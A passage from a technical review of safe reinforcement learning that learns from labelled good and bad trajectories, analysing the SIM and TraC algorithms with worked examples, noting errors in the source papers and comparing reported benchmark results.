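The full labelling rule gives a different result. If both return thresholds are 3.5, the direct path through s2 is bad because its return is only 3, even though it has the lowest cost. Only the two paths with returns of 4 and 5 are good. A policy that produces them equally often has an expected return of 4.5 and an expected cost of 2.5, both higher than those of π_0. The expected cost is still within the limit of 3, but the example shows that a stricter return threshold can push it closer to that limit.

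The example also shows that the objective doesn't match the proof. The objective penalises each step of a bad run separately, whereas the proof uses a penalty on the probability of the whole run. The move from s0 to s1 is harmless, but the objective discourages it too because it belongs to the bad run. With w = 0.5 and φ(x) = e^x, the best policy under this objective moves to s1 about 35 per cent of the time instead of 40, and its expected return is 3.53 instead of 3.6. The loss is small, but π* isn't optimal for the objective as written.

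### Bad runs alone, unsafe starting policies and an oracle

Proposition 2 covers w = 0, where the agent learns only from bad runs. Any policy that never produces a bad run is then optimal, whatever else it does. Hoang and colleagues prove with an example that this can lower the return. The agent has three actions:

| Action | Return | Cost | Starting policy | Also optimal at w = 0 | Good runs rescaled |
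|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Expected return | | | 5.8 | 4 | 6.75 |

The limit is 2, so only action 1 is bad. The policy in the fifth column never takes it, but mostly chooses the weaker of the two safe actions, so its return falls from 5.8 to 4. (The paper mistakenly gives the starting return as 5.6.) Bad runs show the agent which actions to avoid, but not which of the safe actions is better. Cloning the good runs as well would keep actions 2 and 3 in their old proportions and raise the return to 6.75.

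The proposition also states that the resulting policy is feasible, but the paper's proof doesn't cover this claim, and the claim fails if some run has both a high return and a cost over the limit. Suppose the starting policy also chose a fourth action 1 per cent of the time, with a return of 9 and a cost of 10. That run is not bad under the definition in Proposition 1, because its return is above average. A policy that always chose the fourth action would then be optimal at w = 0, with a cost five times the limit.

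Proposition 3 makes three further claims about π*:

- If the bad runs are those with below-average return and above-average cost, π* has at least as high an expected return as π_0 and no higher an expected cost. This holds even if π_0 isn't feasible, but the cost may not fall far enough to meet the limit.
- If π_0 isn't feasible and the bad runs are all those over the limit, π* is feasible. Every remaining run costs at most c_max, so their average does too. Nothing guarantees the return, because the expensive runs may have been the lucrative ones.
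- If nobody knows the cost function but an oracle can tell which runs broke the limit, removing those runs gives the same guarantee.

An oracle here is any source of correct yes-or-no answers about whole runs. The proof uses only the fact that each remaining run is within the limit, not the size of its cost. A person who can recognise an unsafe drive on video could therefore serve as the oracle when nobody has managed to write down a cost function. The Lagrangian methods described earlier can't use such answers directly, because they require the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit.

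### When luck decides the label

All of this requires that a policy with zero probability of bad runs exists. Hoang and colleagues concede that it may not, because of the environment's dynamics or the make-up of the bad set. The probability of a run is a product of two kinds of factor:

P_π(τ) = P(s_0) Π_t π(a_t|s_t) P(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t)

Training changes only the factors π(a_t|s_t), not how the environment responds. If the same actions sometimes produce a good run and sometimes a bad one, no policy can produce the good run without risking the bad one.

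In a simple example, a robot chooses once between going fast and going slowly. Going fast returns 20 but has a one in ten chance of an accident that costs 300, so its expected cost is 30. Going slowly always returns 10 and costs nothing. The limit on expected cost is 18. The starting policy chooses each action half the time, so its expected return and expected cost are both 15, which makes it feasible.

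With R_G at 15 and R_B at 10, the only good runs are the fast ones without an accident, and their cost is zero. Slow runs get no label. A policy that clones the good runs always goes fast, and its expected cost is 30. This exceeds the limit by two thirds, although the original policy was feasible.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) describes the same error in general terms. Selecting successful runs favours both good actions and lucky responses from the environment. A policy trained on those runs copies the actions "but cannot re-create the luck".

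The example also shows why the second and third claims of Proposition 3 can be empty. If the starting policy always goes fast, its expected cost is 30, and removing the runs over the limit leaves only fast runs, so the clone is the same as the starting policy. The proposition's ideal policy would have to go fast without ever having an accident, and no such policy exists.

This version is not a counterexample to Proposition 1, because the accident run returns 20, which is above average, so the narrower definition doesn't count it as bad. But suppose an accident also cuts the return to 5. The starting policy then has an expected return of 14.25, and the accident runs are bad under Proposition 1 as well. Removing them raises the average return of the remaining runs to 14.74, consistent with the proposition. But the clone of those runs goes fast 47 per cent of the time and still has accidents,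 and its expected return is 14.03, which is lower than the starting policy's.

Hoang and colleagues suggest that a policy gets closer to the ideal by avoiding state-action pairs that appear more often in bad runs than in good ones, even if no ideal policy exists. This advice is wrong for the robot, because going fast appears in nine good runs for every bad one. With φ(x) = e^x, the penalty on bad runs does not change the best policy until the penalty's weight exceeds 90 per cent.

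No weight can be right in general, because the labels don't record how large a breach was. If an accident had a cost of 19 instead of 300, every label would stay the same, but always going fast would have an expected cost of 1.9 and would be the best policy. An algorithm that is given only the labels and the actions has to give the same answer in both cases.

Comparing frequencies within each set loses even the ratio of nine to one. Hoang and colleagues define separate occupancy measures for the good and the bad runs, each of which adds up to one, and their practical algorithm, SIM, builds on these. Going fast makes up all of both sets, so the ratio of the two frequencies is 1. It would also be 1 if nine fast runs out of ten ended in an accident. Raising R_B to 12 makes the comparison more misleading, because slow runs then count as bad. Going fast then makes up one eleventh of the bad set,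 so the comparison favours it by 11 to 1. If nine fast runs out of ten ended in an accident, with an expected cost of 270, the comparison would still favour going fast by about 2 to 1.

Imitating good runs works much better in a deterministic environment. Russo notes that the successful runs and the policy that imitates them then have the same occupancy measure. Expected cost depends only on occupancy, so from a fixed starting state an exact clone of the good runs has the same average cost as those runs, which is within the limit. Single runs can still exceed it. Suppose a robot reaches two hazard zones, each costing 10 to cross, and independently crosses each one half the time. Runs that cross both cost 20, which is over the limit of 18. If all other runs are good, a third of them cross only the first zone and a third cross only the second. A clone that doesn't remember whether it crossed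 the first zone will cross both in one run out of nine, exceeding the limit even though its average cost is only 6.7.

The standard robot tasks involve some luck. In the Goal task, a run can earn a high return at low cost without skilful avoidance if the randomly placed goals happen to fall on open floor. Such luck might also have contributed to the breaches by policies cloned from safe runs in Liu and colleagues' test.

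### The same criticism of return-conditioned learning

Researchers had already found this problem in return-conditioned learning, a related family of methods that does not use costs. These methods train a model to predict the next action from the current state and the return the run eventually achieved. To act, the model receives a high target return and predicts the action that would go with it. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, which uses the same kind of neural network as a language model.

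*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates the flaw with a gambling task. One of its three actions always returns 1. Another returns 1 half the time but otherwise loses so much that its average is −2.5. When the data contain each action equally often, a third of the runs that return 1 come from the gamble. A policy cloned from those runs gambles a third of the time, so its expected return is −0.17 instead of 1. A trained Decision Transformer did about as badly, with −0.02. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, training on all five million frames instead of 5 per cent of them brought no improvement.

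They also prove that, with unlimited data, a policy cloned from the runs with a given outcome reliably reproduces that outcome only if selecting those runs does not change how the environment responds to actions. The robot example fails this condition because going fast is followed by an accident 10 per cent of the time in the full data but never in the good runs.

Their remedy, ESPER, groups runs by what the agent did, using a network that learns to leave out information about chance events. It then gives each run the average return of its group. This raised the return in the gambling task to the maximum of 1, and the success rate in 2048 from 57 to 81 per cent. A similar method for safety could label each run with the average cost of its group. All fast runs would then get a cost of 30 and count as bad, whether or not they had an accident. But Paster and colleagues tested only returns,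 and they warn that the grouping can fail if the environment is too hard to model.

The closest theoretical match to cloning good runs is in work by Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* They analyse a method that sorts runs by return and clones only the top fraction. If g is the return needed to make the cut, the clone's expected return falls short of g by at most

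ε (1/α + 2) H²

Here H is the number of steps in a run, with a reward of at most 1 per step. The chance of an unexpected outcome at any step is at most ε, and α is the lowest chance, over all starting states, that a run meets the cutoff. For runs of 1,000 steps and α = 0.5, the bound is four million times ε. One unexpected outcome per million steps gives a possible shortfall of 4, which is negligible next to the maximum return of 1,000. One per thousand steps gives 4,000, which is more than the maximum return, so the bound guarantees nothing. Random starting states don't weaken the bound. The theorem is about return, but luck can affect cost labels in the same way.

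The problem gets worse when the good action is rare in the data. In one of their examples, adapted here to round numbers, one action succeeds 99 per cent of the time, but the data-collecting policy chooses it only 1 per cent of the time. The policy otherwise chooses an action that succeeds 1 per cent of the time. Each action therefore produces half of the successful runs, so a policy cloned from those runs chooses the worse action half the time.

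### What imitating success does improve

Cloning the good runs does come with a guarantee, but for a different quantity. By Bayes' rule, the clone's probability of an action is

π_+(a|s) = π_0(a|s) × P(good | s, a) / P(good | s)

An action becomes more likely if it leads to a good run more often than average. Russo proves that this change never lowers the chance of success, even in a random environment. The clone is the exact solution to a trust-region problem. It achieves the largest predicted gain in the chance of success for a limited change in the policy, as CPO and TRPO are designed to do for return. The data determine the size of that change.

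The relative gain at each state is at least as large as what Russo calls action-influence. This is the variance of the success probabilities across the actions that π_0 takes, divided by the square of their mean. If two actions succeed with probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505, the influence is 0.0001, and one round of cloning closes only 1 per cent of the gap to the better action. Cloning therefore barely changes the policy when the labels hardly depend on the agent's choices.

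For the robot with R_G at 15, the success probabilities are 0 for going slowly and 0.9 for going fast. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.45, so the influence is 1 and the chance of a good run doubles, from 45 to 90 per cent. The expected cost also doubles, from 15 to 30. Russo warns about this kind of mismatch, since return thresholds can speed up improvement but may pull the policy away from the true objective.

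His guarantee also applies to a single, fixed definition of success. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) found that labelling each run with whatever outcome it reached and then imitating it does not necessarily improve the policy.

Repeating the process with fresh runs solves part of the problem. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that repeated rounds converge to the best policy among those that use only actions the starting policy already takes. This would fix the gambling example, since the safe action returns 1 every time and the gamble does so only half the time. Their theorem assumes exact success probabilities, not estimates from a limited number of runs.

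It would not solve the robot's problem, because the best policy in this sense is the one most likely to produce a good run. With R_G at 15, that policy always goes fast and breaks the limit. With R_G at 10, slow runs also count as good and succeed every time, so the share of fast runs falls from 50 per cent to 26 per cent after ten rounds and eventually to zero, leaving the robot with a return of 10. Neither threshold leads to the best feasible policy, which goes fast 60 per cent of the time and has an expected return of 16 and an expected cost of exactly 18.

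Hoang and colleagues' own tests of cloning were also discouraging. In two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, cloning good runs earned the highest reward of the methods compared but broke the cost limit. The objective that used both good and bad runs produced policies that were either unsafe or low in reward. Drift into unfamiliar states, too little data and lucky labels could all have contributed, and the tests don't separate their effects. Hoang and colleagues therefore based SIM on matching occupancy measures, which they describe as much harder to analyse. The three propositions don't extend to SIM.

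## The SIM algorithm and its tests

Hoang and colleagues designed SIM (self-imitation safe reinforcement learning) for an agent that keeps gathering new runs as it trains. SIM starts from a policy that already earns some reward, sorts its runs into good and bad, and trains a discriminator on the two sets. The discriminator then supplies the reward for the next policy update, replacing the environment's reward and cost.

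### One round of training

Each round has five steps:

1. The current policy produces a batch of runs.
2. The algorithm sets R_B, the return below which a run is bad, to the batch's average return minus one standard deviation.
3. It applies the labelling rule and adds the labelled runs to the good and bad sets, which also keep the runs from earlier rounds.
4. It trains the discriminator, K, to give high outputs for state-action pairs from the bad set and low outputs for a mixture that comes half from the new batch and half from the good set.
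5. PPO updates the policy with a reward calculated from K.

R_G, the return that a good run must reach, stays fixed at about the average return of the starting policy. R_B rises as the policy improves, but only up to a ceiling, which in the Safety-Gymnasium tasks is the higher of R_G/2 and R_G − 5. If R_G is 15, the ceiling is 10. A batch with an average return of 12 and a standard deviation of 3 gives an R_B of 9. If the average later rises to 14 and the standard deviation falls to 2, the formula gives 12, but R_B stops at 10.

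The discriminator maximises

J = E_bad[ln K(s, a)] + ½ E_current[ln(1 − K(s, a))] + ½ E_good[ln(1 − K(s, a))]

Suppose one state-action pair makes up a share b of the bad set, g of the good set and p of the current policy's steps. Its share of the mixture is m = (p + g)/2. As with the ordinary discriminator described earlier, J is highest when K = b/(b + m), so K/(1 − K) = b/m. The intended reward is ln(m/b), which is positive for pairs more common in the mixture than in the bad set. The table shows this calculation for four kinds of pair, using invented shares.

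| State-action pair | b | g | p | m | K | Intended reward, ln(m/b) | Reward as printed, ln(b/m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving into a hazard zone | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.67 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| Swerving around a zone | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.20 | 1.39 | −1.39 |
| Crossing open floor | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversing along a wall (new) | 0.001% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.01 | 4.61 | −4.61 |

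SIM is meant to maximise KL(M‖B), the divergence of the mixture M from the bad data B. If the policy visits a pair slightly more often, this divergence changes at a rate of ½ ln(m/b) plus a constant that is the same for every pair. Optimising the policy for the intended reward therefore moves the mixture away from the bad data.

The good half of the mixture matters most for useful actions that the policy seldom takes. Suppose a pair makes up 0.5 per cent of the good data, 0.1 per cent of the bad data and only 0.01 per cent of the current steps. Its reward is ln(0.255/0.1), or 0.94. Without the good data in the mixture, the reward would be ln(0.01/0.1), or −2.30, and training would make the action even rarer.

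### An inverted fraction

The last column of the table follows the formulas in the paper's main text, where the fraction inside the KL divergence is upside down. The background section has the same error, but here it affects the policy update. Hoang and colleagues set out to maximise the divergence but write it with ln(b/m), which gives its negative. The policy's reward in their pseudocode, ln(K/(1 − K)), also equals ln(b/m). Taken literally, the algorithm rewards the robot for driving into hazards and penalises it for avoiding them.

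An appendix gives another objective for K, which they say they used for stability:

E_bad[−K − K²/a] + ½ E_current[K − K²/a] + ½ E_good[K − K²/a]

The best K is now (a/2)(m − b)/(m + b), where a is a constant. With a = 2, K is −0.33 for driving into the zone and 0.60 for swerving around it. K is therefore high for pairs from the mixture, the opposite of the main text, so a policy trained to maximise K learns the intended behaviour.

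The two parts of the paper are still inconsistent. The main text restricts K to between 0 and 1, and the logarithm in the reward is undefined for negative K. Since the reported policies were safe, the experiments presumably used the intended sign, but the only way to confirm which formula produced the results is to check the released code in the SIM-RL repository.

### Why SIM counts as non-adversarial

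Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a discriminator to tell the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and trains the policy to make the two indistinguishable. These opposing objectives can make training unstable.

In SIM, training K raises the score J, and moving the policy away from the bad data broadly does too, so Hoang and colleagues call the method non-adversarial. With the best possible K, J is −1.39 when the mixture and the bad data are identical and 0 when they have no pairs in common. The method is non-adversarial only with the intended reward, because the printed one would make the mixture resemble the bad data and so lower J.

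The drawback of this cooperation is that a SIM policy has no definite target. It can keep increasing the divergence by going anywhere the bad set doesn't cover, whereas a GAIL policy has met its objective once its behaviour matches the demonstrations.

### Behaviour that neither set contains

Reversing along a wall has the highest intended reward in the table, more than three times that of the swerve, although no good run contains it. For any pair missing from the good set, m is p/2 and the reward is ln(p/(2b)). The reward is positive whenever b is less than half of p, and it grows without limit as b approaches zero. A real network keeps the reward finite, and the appendix's objective caps it, but new behaviour still gets a high reward because it has not yet appeared in a bad run.

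The growing bad set can correct this. If reversing along the wall leads to high costs or very low returns, the new runs enter the bad set and b rises. If p is still 0.1 per cent when b reaches 0.2 per cent, the reward is ln(0.1/0.2), or −0.69, and the policy learns to stop reversing along the wall.

However, the correction can be slow because the bad set keeps all its old runs. If each round fills the paper's buffer of 50,000 steps, it produces 50 runs of 1,000 steps. Suppose the bad set already holds 1,000 runs without the manoeuvre, and every new run is bad and contains it. Then b reaches half of p only after another 1,000 runs, which takes 20 rounds or a million steps. Until then, the policy earns a positive reward for the behaviour that makes its runs bad.

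If the new behaviour leads to runs that get no label, SIM does not correct it. This happens in the earlier example of the robot that can go fast and risk a costly accident, or go slowly and safely. Its starting policy has an average return of 15, so R_G is 15. Fast runs are labelled bad if an accident occurs and good otherwise, while slow runs have a return of 10 and get no label.

Going fast makes up all of the good set, all of the bad set and half of the current behaviour, so its reward is ln(0.75/1), or −0.29. Going slowly appears in neither set, so its reward has no upper limit. The policy therefore learns to always go slowly. R_B never rises above 10, so the slow runs never count as bad. The robot ends up safe with a return of 10, although the best feasible policy returns 16. Unlike cloning, SIM errs towards caution here, but only because the cautious action happens to be the one without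 a label.

### What remains of the cost limit

Hoang and colleagues present SIM as solving the original constrained problem directly, without estimating costs. This is true only of the labels, because SIM uses neither the cost nor the return after labelling. PPO then maximises the discounted sum of a reward that K assigns to each step, usually with a critic that estimates this sum. Errors in K or the critic can distort what the policy learns at particular states, much as errors in a cost critic can.

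SIM also doesn't directly check average cost. When the average exceeds the limit, SIM only adds more runs to the bad set, whereas PPO-Lagrangian raises the penalty on cost. How much the added runs change the reward depends on the size and contents of both the good and bad sets. The constraint in the policy update is therefore a substitute for the CMDP's constraint, even though the labels use each run's true cost.

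### Results on six tasks

The main experiments used six Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 18. A point robot and a car each had three separate tasks, which were to reach goals, press buttons and push a box. Hoang and colleagues made two of the car's tasks easier by removing the moving obstacles from the button task and the pillar from the pushing task, so the results on those two don't carry over directly to the standard versions.

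The starting policy was trained with PPO-Lagrangian at a looser cost limit of 28. A policy trained under a strict limit may explore too little to find high rewards. The looser limit yields more high-return runs and more unsafe ones, which fill both the good and bad trajectory sets. SIM then had to lower the cost below 18 without sacrificing return.

The baselines were PPO without a constraint, PPO-Lagrangian, CPO, FOCOPS (first-order constrained optimisation in policy space) and CUP (constrained update projection). FOCOPS and CUP are later methods that also build the constraint into each policy update. Over six training runs, SIM earned the highest average reward of the safe methods on all six tasks, and PPO-Lagrangian came second overall. Unconstrained PPO generally earned more but far exceeded the limit.

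Some of SIM's lead over the safe baselines on the two pushing tasks may come from better exploration. SIM matched or beat even unconstrained PPO on these tasks, which better handling of the constraint can't explain. When Hoang and colleagues removed the cost limit from both tasks and set R_G to 11 for the point robot and 8 for the car, SIM did much better than PPO. Imitating rare high-return runs seems to help where rewards are hard to find.

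The results also don't include the share of runs that exceed the cost limit of 18. The labels penalise every such run, but the comparison uses average cost. Reporting the share would have shown whether SIM achieves more than a limit on average cost would require.

SIM also did best in tests where robots circled inside a safe region or ran under a speed limit. Hoang and colleagues consider these tests easier than the main tasks because they involve little randomness, and they note that every algorithm learned the speed-limit tasks well.

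### Which parts of SIM matter

On two of the six tasks, Hoang and colleagues compared SIM with five alternatives. Two were versions of SIM, one trained without the good data and one without the bad data. The other three were versions of GAIL that used only good runs, only bad runs, or both with a separate discriminator for each. Full SIM clearly did best, and its training was more stable. It also did better than the two forms of cloning covered earlier.

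The version of SIM without bad data is a weak test, however. They say that they made it by deleting the bad term from J, which leaves

½ E_current[ln(1 − K)] + ½ E_good[ln(1 − K)]

This expression is highest when K is zero everywhere, so the discriminator distinguishes nothing and every pair gets the same reward. Deleting the bad term from the appendix's objective also makes the reward constant, with K equal to a/2 everywhere. If the comparison was run as described, its failure is little evidence about whether bad runs contain useful information. GAIL with only good runs is a fairer test because its discriminator still compares the policy with the good data, but GAIL also differs from SIM in being adversarial.

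The version without good data still has a meaningful objective. It compares the current policy with the bad set, so it cannot promote rare good actions, as in the example where the reward fell from 0.94 to −2.30. Its poor results are stronger evidence that the good half of the mixture matters.

Hoang and colleagues also varied the number of initial good runs from 5 to 500 and found that larger sets gave better results. They suggest that more examples reduce the exploration needed to learn what separates good runs from bad ones.

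### The starting policy and its extra training

To test how much SIM depends on a good start, Hoang and colleagues trained starting policies for 10, 20 and 30 million steps on the car's button and pushing tasks.

| Steps before SIM | Button task: average return | Button task: R_G | Pushing task: average return | Pushing task: R_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 5.3 | 7.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 20 million | 8.92 | 9.0 | 5.07 | 5.0 |
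| 30 million | 14.4 | 15.0 | 6.85 | 8.0 |

SIM earned less reward when it started from the two weaker policies than from the 30-million-step policy, but it beat PPO-Lagrangian in every case. It therefore doesn't need a fully trained policy to start from. However, all the starting policies had at least 10 million steps of PPO-Lagrangian training, and the best results came from the one trained for 30 million.

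The experiments don't include a control that would separate the effect of the labels from that of this head start. A researcher could train PPO-Lagrangian at a limit of 28, lower the limit to 18, and continue for as many steps as SIM used. If the result matched SIM's, the gain would come from the looser start and the longer training. Otherwise, the labels and the discriminator would account for more of the gain.

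Other tests show why this control matters. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark with eight simulated environments, PPO-Lagrangian, SIM's main rival, had the highest safety percentage of the baselines and was the only one to meet every cost limit on Levels 2 and 3. The Level 1 comparison followed 500 million training steps, more than sixteen times as many as SIM's longest-trained starting policy had. The environments differ from SIM's, so the result doesn't predict how PPO-Lagrangian would do on the six tasks with more steps, but it shows that the method can perform well with enough training.

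### Yes-or-no labels and limits on the worst runs

In another experiment, the agent had only an oracle's yes-or-no answer about each run in place of a cost function. The starting policy came from unconstrained PPO, so no Lagrangian method was involved. Hoang and colleagues report that SIM produced safe policies with competitive rewards on the point robot's goal task and the car's pushing task. This is their best evidence that SIM can work without a Lagrangian starting policy.

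They also adapted SIM to limit conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst runs. A good run then needs enough return and must satisfy

C(τ) + 0.80 σ ≤ c_max

where σ is the standard deviation of cost across the collected runs. The factor 0.80 applies to the worst half of runs and assumes that costs follow a normal distribution. If σ is 10 and the limit is 18, a good run may cost at most 10.

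This rule fails when accidents are rare. The robot in the first section has a run cost of 10 nine times out of ten and 100 the tenth time, so the standard deviation of its costs is 27. The margin is then 21.5, which is more than the limit of 18. Even a run with zero cost could not count as good, so the good set would stop growing when the agent most needs safe examples.

In two environments, the adapted SIM and a version of PPO with the same kind of constraint had the same average cost, but SIM earned more reward. WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic), an earlier method for this problem, did poorly. Because the comparison used average cost, it doesn't show that SIM controlled the worst runs any better.

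### A failed run and the need for feasible examples

When Hoang and colleagues started SIM from six different random policies, one of the six runs never reached a high reward. They attribute such failures to starting policies that rarely find good actions. With a fixed R_G, such a policy may produce almost no trajectories that qualify as good, so the agent has little to imitate.

Hoang and colleagues fixed the failed training run by resetting R_G in each round to the average return of the latest batch plus two standard deviations. If the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, a trajectory needs a return of only 4 to count as good, and the threshold rises as the policy improves. The agent then did better than both the original SIM and PPO from the same start. But if returns are roughly normally distributed, only about 2 per cent of trajectories exceed the threshold, or about one in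 a batch of 50, and that one must also stay within the cost limit. They concede that the moving threshold can't match a fixed one that the policy is able to reach.

Moving R_G doesn't help if the problem is the cost limit. SIM's developers acknowledge that it will not work when feasible runs are hard to generate, for instance because the limit is very strict. Suppose a robot has a 0.5 per cent chance of incurring 1 unit of cost at each of 1,000 steps, independently. Its average cost is 5, so nearly every run meets a limit of 18. Under a limit of zero, only 0.995^1000, or about 0.7 per cent, of its runs qualify. A batch of 50 would then yield about one feasible run every three rounds, and some of those would have returns too low to count as good. A Lagrangian method can still learn because it penalises a run with a cost of 3 less than one with a cost of 8, whereas SIM labels both bad.

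### Later comparisons

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, tested SIM again. Varakantham also co-wrote the SIM paper, so the study is not independent, but its results are less favourable to SIM. With known costs, SIM and PPO-Lagrangian performed about equally well over eleven tasks. PPO-Lagrangian had the higher return on seven, and SIM had the lower cost or violation rate on six. These figures are for the best training run of each method, so they do not show how often either one failed.

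The seven tasks with a limit of zero are also relevant to SIM's acknowledged weakness. On six of them, SIM's best run incurred cost on fewer than 0.5 per cent of steps, so SIM does not always fail under a strict limit. On the seventh, in which a car circles inside a boundary, the figure was 5.4 per cent, compared with 0.84 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian.

The remaining four tasks had limits of 35 or 40. The table gives the return, with the average cost in brackets.

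| Task and limit | PPO-Lagrangian, best run | SIM with known costs, best run | SIM with yes-or-no labels, average of six runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goals (40) | 26.2 (34.2) | 26.1 (31.8) | 10.9 (52.8) |
| Car, goals (40) | 27.4 (41.7) | 26.4 (35.4) | 10.9 (33.3) |
| Point robot, pushing (35) | 6.0 (26.1) | 10.8 (27.0) | 3.6 (45.4) |
| Car, pushing (35) | 3.1 (20.5) | 2.7 (21.0) | 1.6 (36.6) |

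With yes-or-no labels, SIM exceeded the limit on three of these four tasks. Hoang and colleagues had reported safe policies on two of the three, the point robot's goal task and the car's pushing task. The excess on each of those two tasks was only about one standard error, so the results don't firmly contradict theirs, but the drop in return is large.

The drop is also puzzling because both versions of SIM should have had the same labels. SIM's rule uses only whether a run's cost was within the limit, and Chirra and colleagues provided that information for every run. Part of the gap must come from comparing a best run with an average. The starting policy could account for much of the rest. PPO-Lagrangian can't train a starting policy when the costs are unknown, and Chirra and colleagues don't specify what SIM started from in either case. If starting from a PPO-Lagrangian policy explains the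 gap, SIM depends on that start more than the original experiment with unconstrained PPO suggested.

Their own method, RLSF (reinforcement learning from safety feedback), uses the labels to estimate which single steps are unsafe, then gives the estimated costs to PPO-Lagrangian. On the goal and pushing tasks, RLSF received a label for every step, far more information than SIM had. The circling and locomotion tasks allow a fairer comparison, because both methods received one label per run and the cost limit was zero. When the point robot circled inside a boundary, RLSF had a return of 36.4 and incurred cost on 1.9 per cent of steps, while SIM had a return of 22.3 and incurred cost on 35.2 per cent. On a running robot with a speed limit, SIM incurred no cost but had a return of only 257, while RLSF had a return of 2,113 and broke the speed limit on 0.06 per cent of steps.

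*TraCeS* (2025) takes a similar approach. It learns from whole-run labels how much each step contributed to a violation, then uses PPO-Lagrangian to enforce the constraint. Its baselines include RLSF but not SIM. Even with the true costs, PPO-Lagrangian's average cost exceeded the limit of 25 on three of the eight tasks in the main results, reaching between 28 and 29. SIM's claim to beat PPO-Lagrangian is based on a six-task comparison that no independent group appears to have repeated.

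## TraC: classifying whole trajectories in a fixed dataset

SIM corrects its mistakes by trying things out in new runs. An agent can't experiment like this in a hospital or a busy shipping lane, so it has to learn from existing records. Gong and colleagues designed TraC (trajectory classification) for this offline setting.

TraC first sorts the recorded runs into a desirable and an undesirable set. It then uses the policy as a classifier of runs. The classifier's output is high if the policy makes a run's actions more likely than a fixed reference policy does. Training raises this output for desirable runs and lowers it for undesirable ones. TraC trains only the policy network and needs no critics or Lagrange multiplier.

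### Sorting the runs

TraC labels every run over the cost limit undesirable. It ranks the safe runs by return, then adds the top x per cent to the desirable set and the bottom y per cent to the undesirable set. It leaves out any safe runs in between.

Each run also gets a weight. With R_min and R_max for the lowest and highest returns in the whole dataset, let

u(τ) = (R(τ) − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

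A desirable run has weight δ + (1 − δ) u(τ), so better runs count for more. A safe but undesirable run has weight δ + (1 − δ)(1 − u(τ)), so worse runs count for more. Every unsafe run has weight 1. The table applies these rules to six invented runs, with a limit of 18, x = 50, y = 25 and δ = 0.7.

| Run | Return | Cost | Set | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 12 | Desirable | 0.97 |
| B | 24 | 17 | Desirable | 0.88 |
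| C | 12 | 5 | Unused | – |
| D | 4 | 0 | Undesirable | 0.97 |
| E | 40 | 19 | Undesirable | 1 |
| F | 0 | 70 | Undesirable | 1 |

As in SIM, the size of a breach makes no difference, so runs E and F have the same weight.

In the experiments, x was 50 for Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym and 25 for MetaDrive. The value of y was 50 for Safety-Gymnasium but zero for the other two. In those two suites, the undesirable set therefore contained only unsafe runs, and return mattered only for choosing and weighting the runs to imitate. (The paper's text sets δ to 0.5 but its list of settings has 0.7. Varying δ made little difference in its tests.)

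### From preferences to a score

The score that TraC gives each run comes from research on human preferences. Suppose a person compares two runs and picks the better one. The regret-based preference model assumes that people judge a run by how close its actions came to the best available ones, not by the reward it happened to collect. It measures this with the optimal advantage A*(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s minus the value of state s under the best policy. With S for the discounted sum of advantages along a run, the probability that the person prefers the first run is

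P = e^(S₁) / (e^(S₁) + e^(S₂)) = σ(S₁ − S₂)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability.

Nobody knows A* in advance, but a standard result removes it. If the agent maximises reward minus a penalty of strength α for diverging from a reference policy π_ref, the best policy is

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) e^(A*(s, a)/α)

Taking logarithms gives A*(s, a) = α ln(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)). An advantage is therefore a log-ratio of two policies, and a method can train the policy directly without first learning a reward function. Contrastive preference learning does this with pairs of runs. TraC has labels on single runs instead, so it drops the second run and uses

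ψ(τ) = Σ_t γ^t α ln(π(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t))

The classifier outputs σ(ψ), which amounts to comparing each run with one that scores zero. The reference policy, cloned from the whole dataset, gives every run a score of zero.

The derivation applies to TraC's labels only by analogy, because the preference model considers only reward, while a TraC label combines return with a cost limit. The log-ratio is therefore an advantage for whatever objective the labels imply, not for the task's reward.

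Suppose a robot's run has three steps, γ is 0.99 and α is 0.2.

| Action | π | π_ref | Log-ratio | Discount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn slightly left | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.470 | 1 | 0.094 |
| Drive on | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Swerve around the hazard | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.099 | 0.98 | 0.215 |

The score is 0.309, so the classifier's output is σ(0.309), or 0.58. Before weighting, the loss is −ln 0.58 = 0.55 if the run is desirable and −ln(1 − 0.58) = 0.86 if it is undesirable.

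Multiplying the three probability ratios gives 1.6 × 1 × 3 = 4.8. Because the environment's probabilities cancel, the whole run is 4.8 times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference policy. A high score means a run is more likely under the trained policy than under the reference policy, but it may still be rare. Gong and colleagues justify the score more loosely, by saying that a high-scoring run is a likely one.

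The experiments used an even simpler score. The policy outputs a single action, and the score replaces ln π with the negative squared distance between that action and the recorded one. A run then scores highly if the policy's actions are closer to the recorded actions than the reference policy's are.

PReSa, a follow-up method from *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2025), subtracts the dataset's average score from each run's score before applying the sigmoid. A run's output therefore exceeds one half only if its score is above that average, rather than above zero.

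### Why the classifier is steadier

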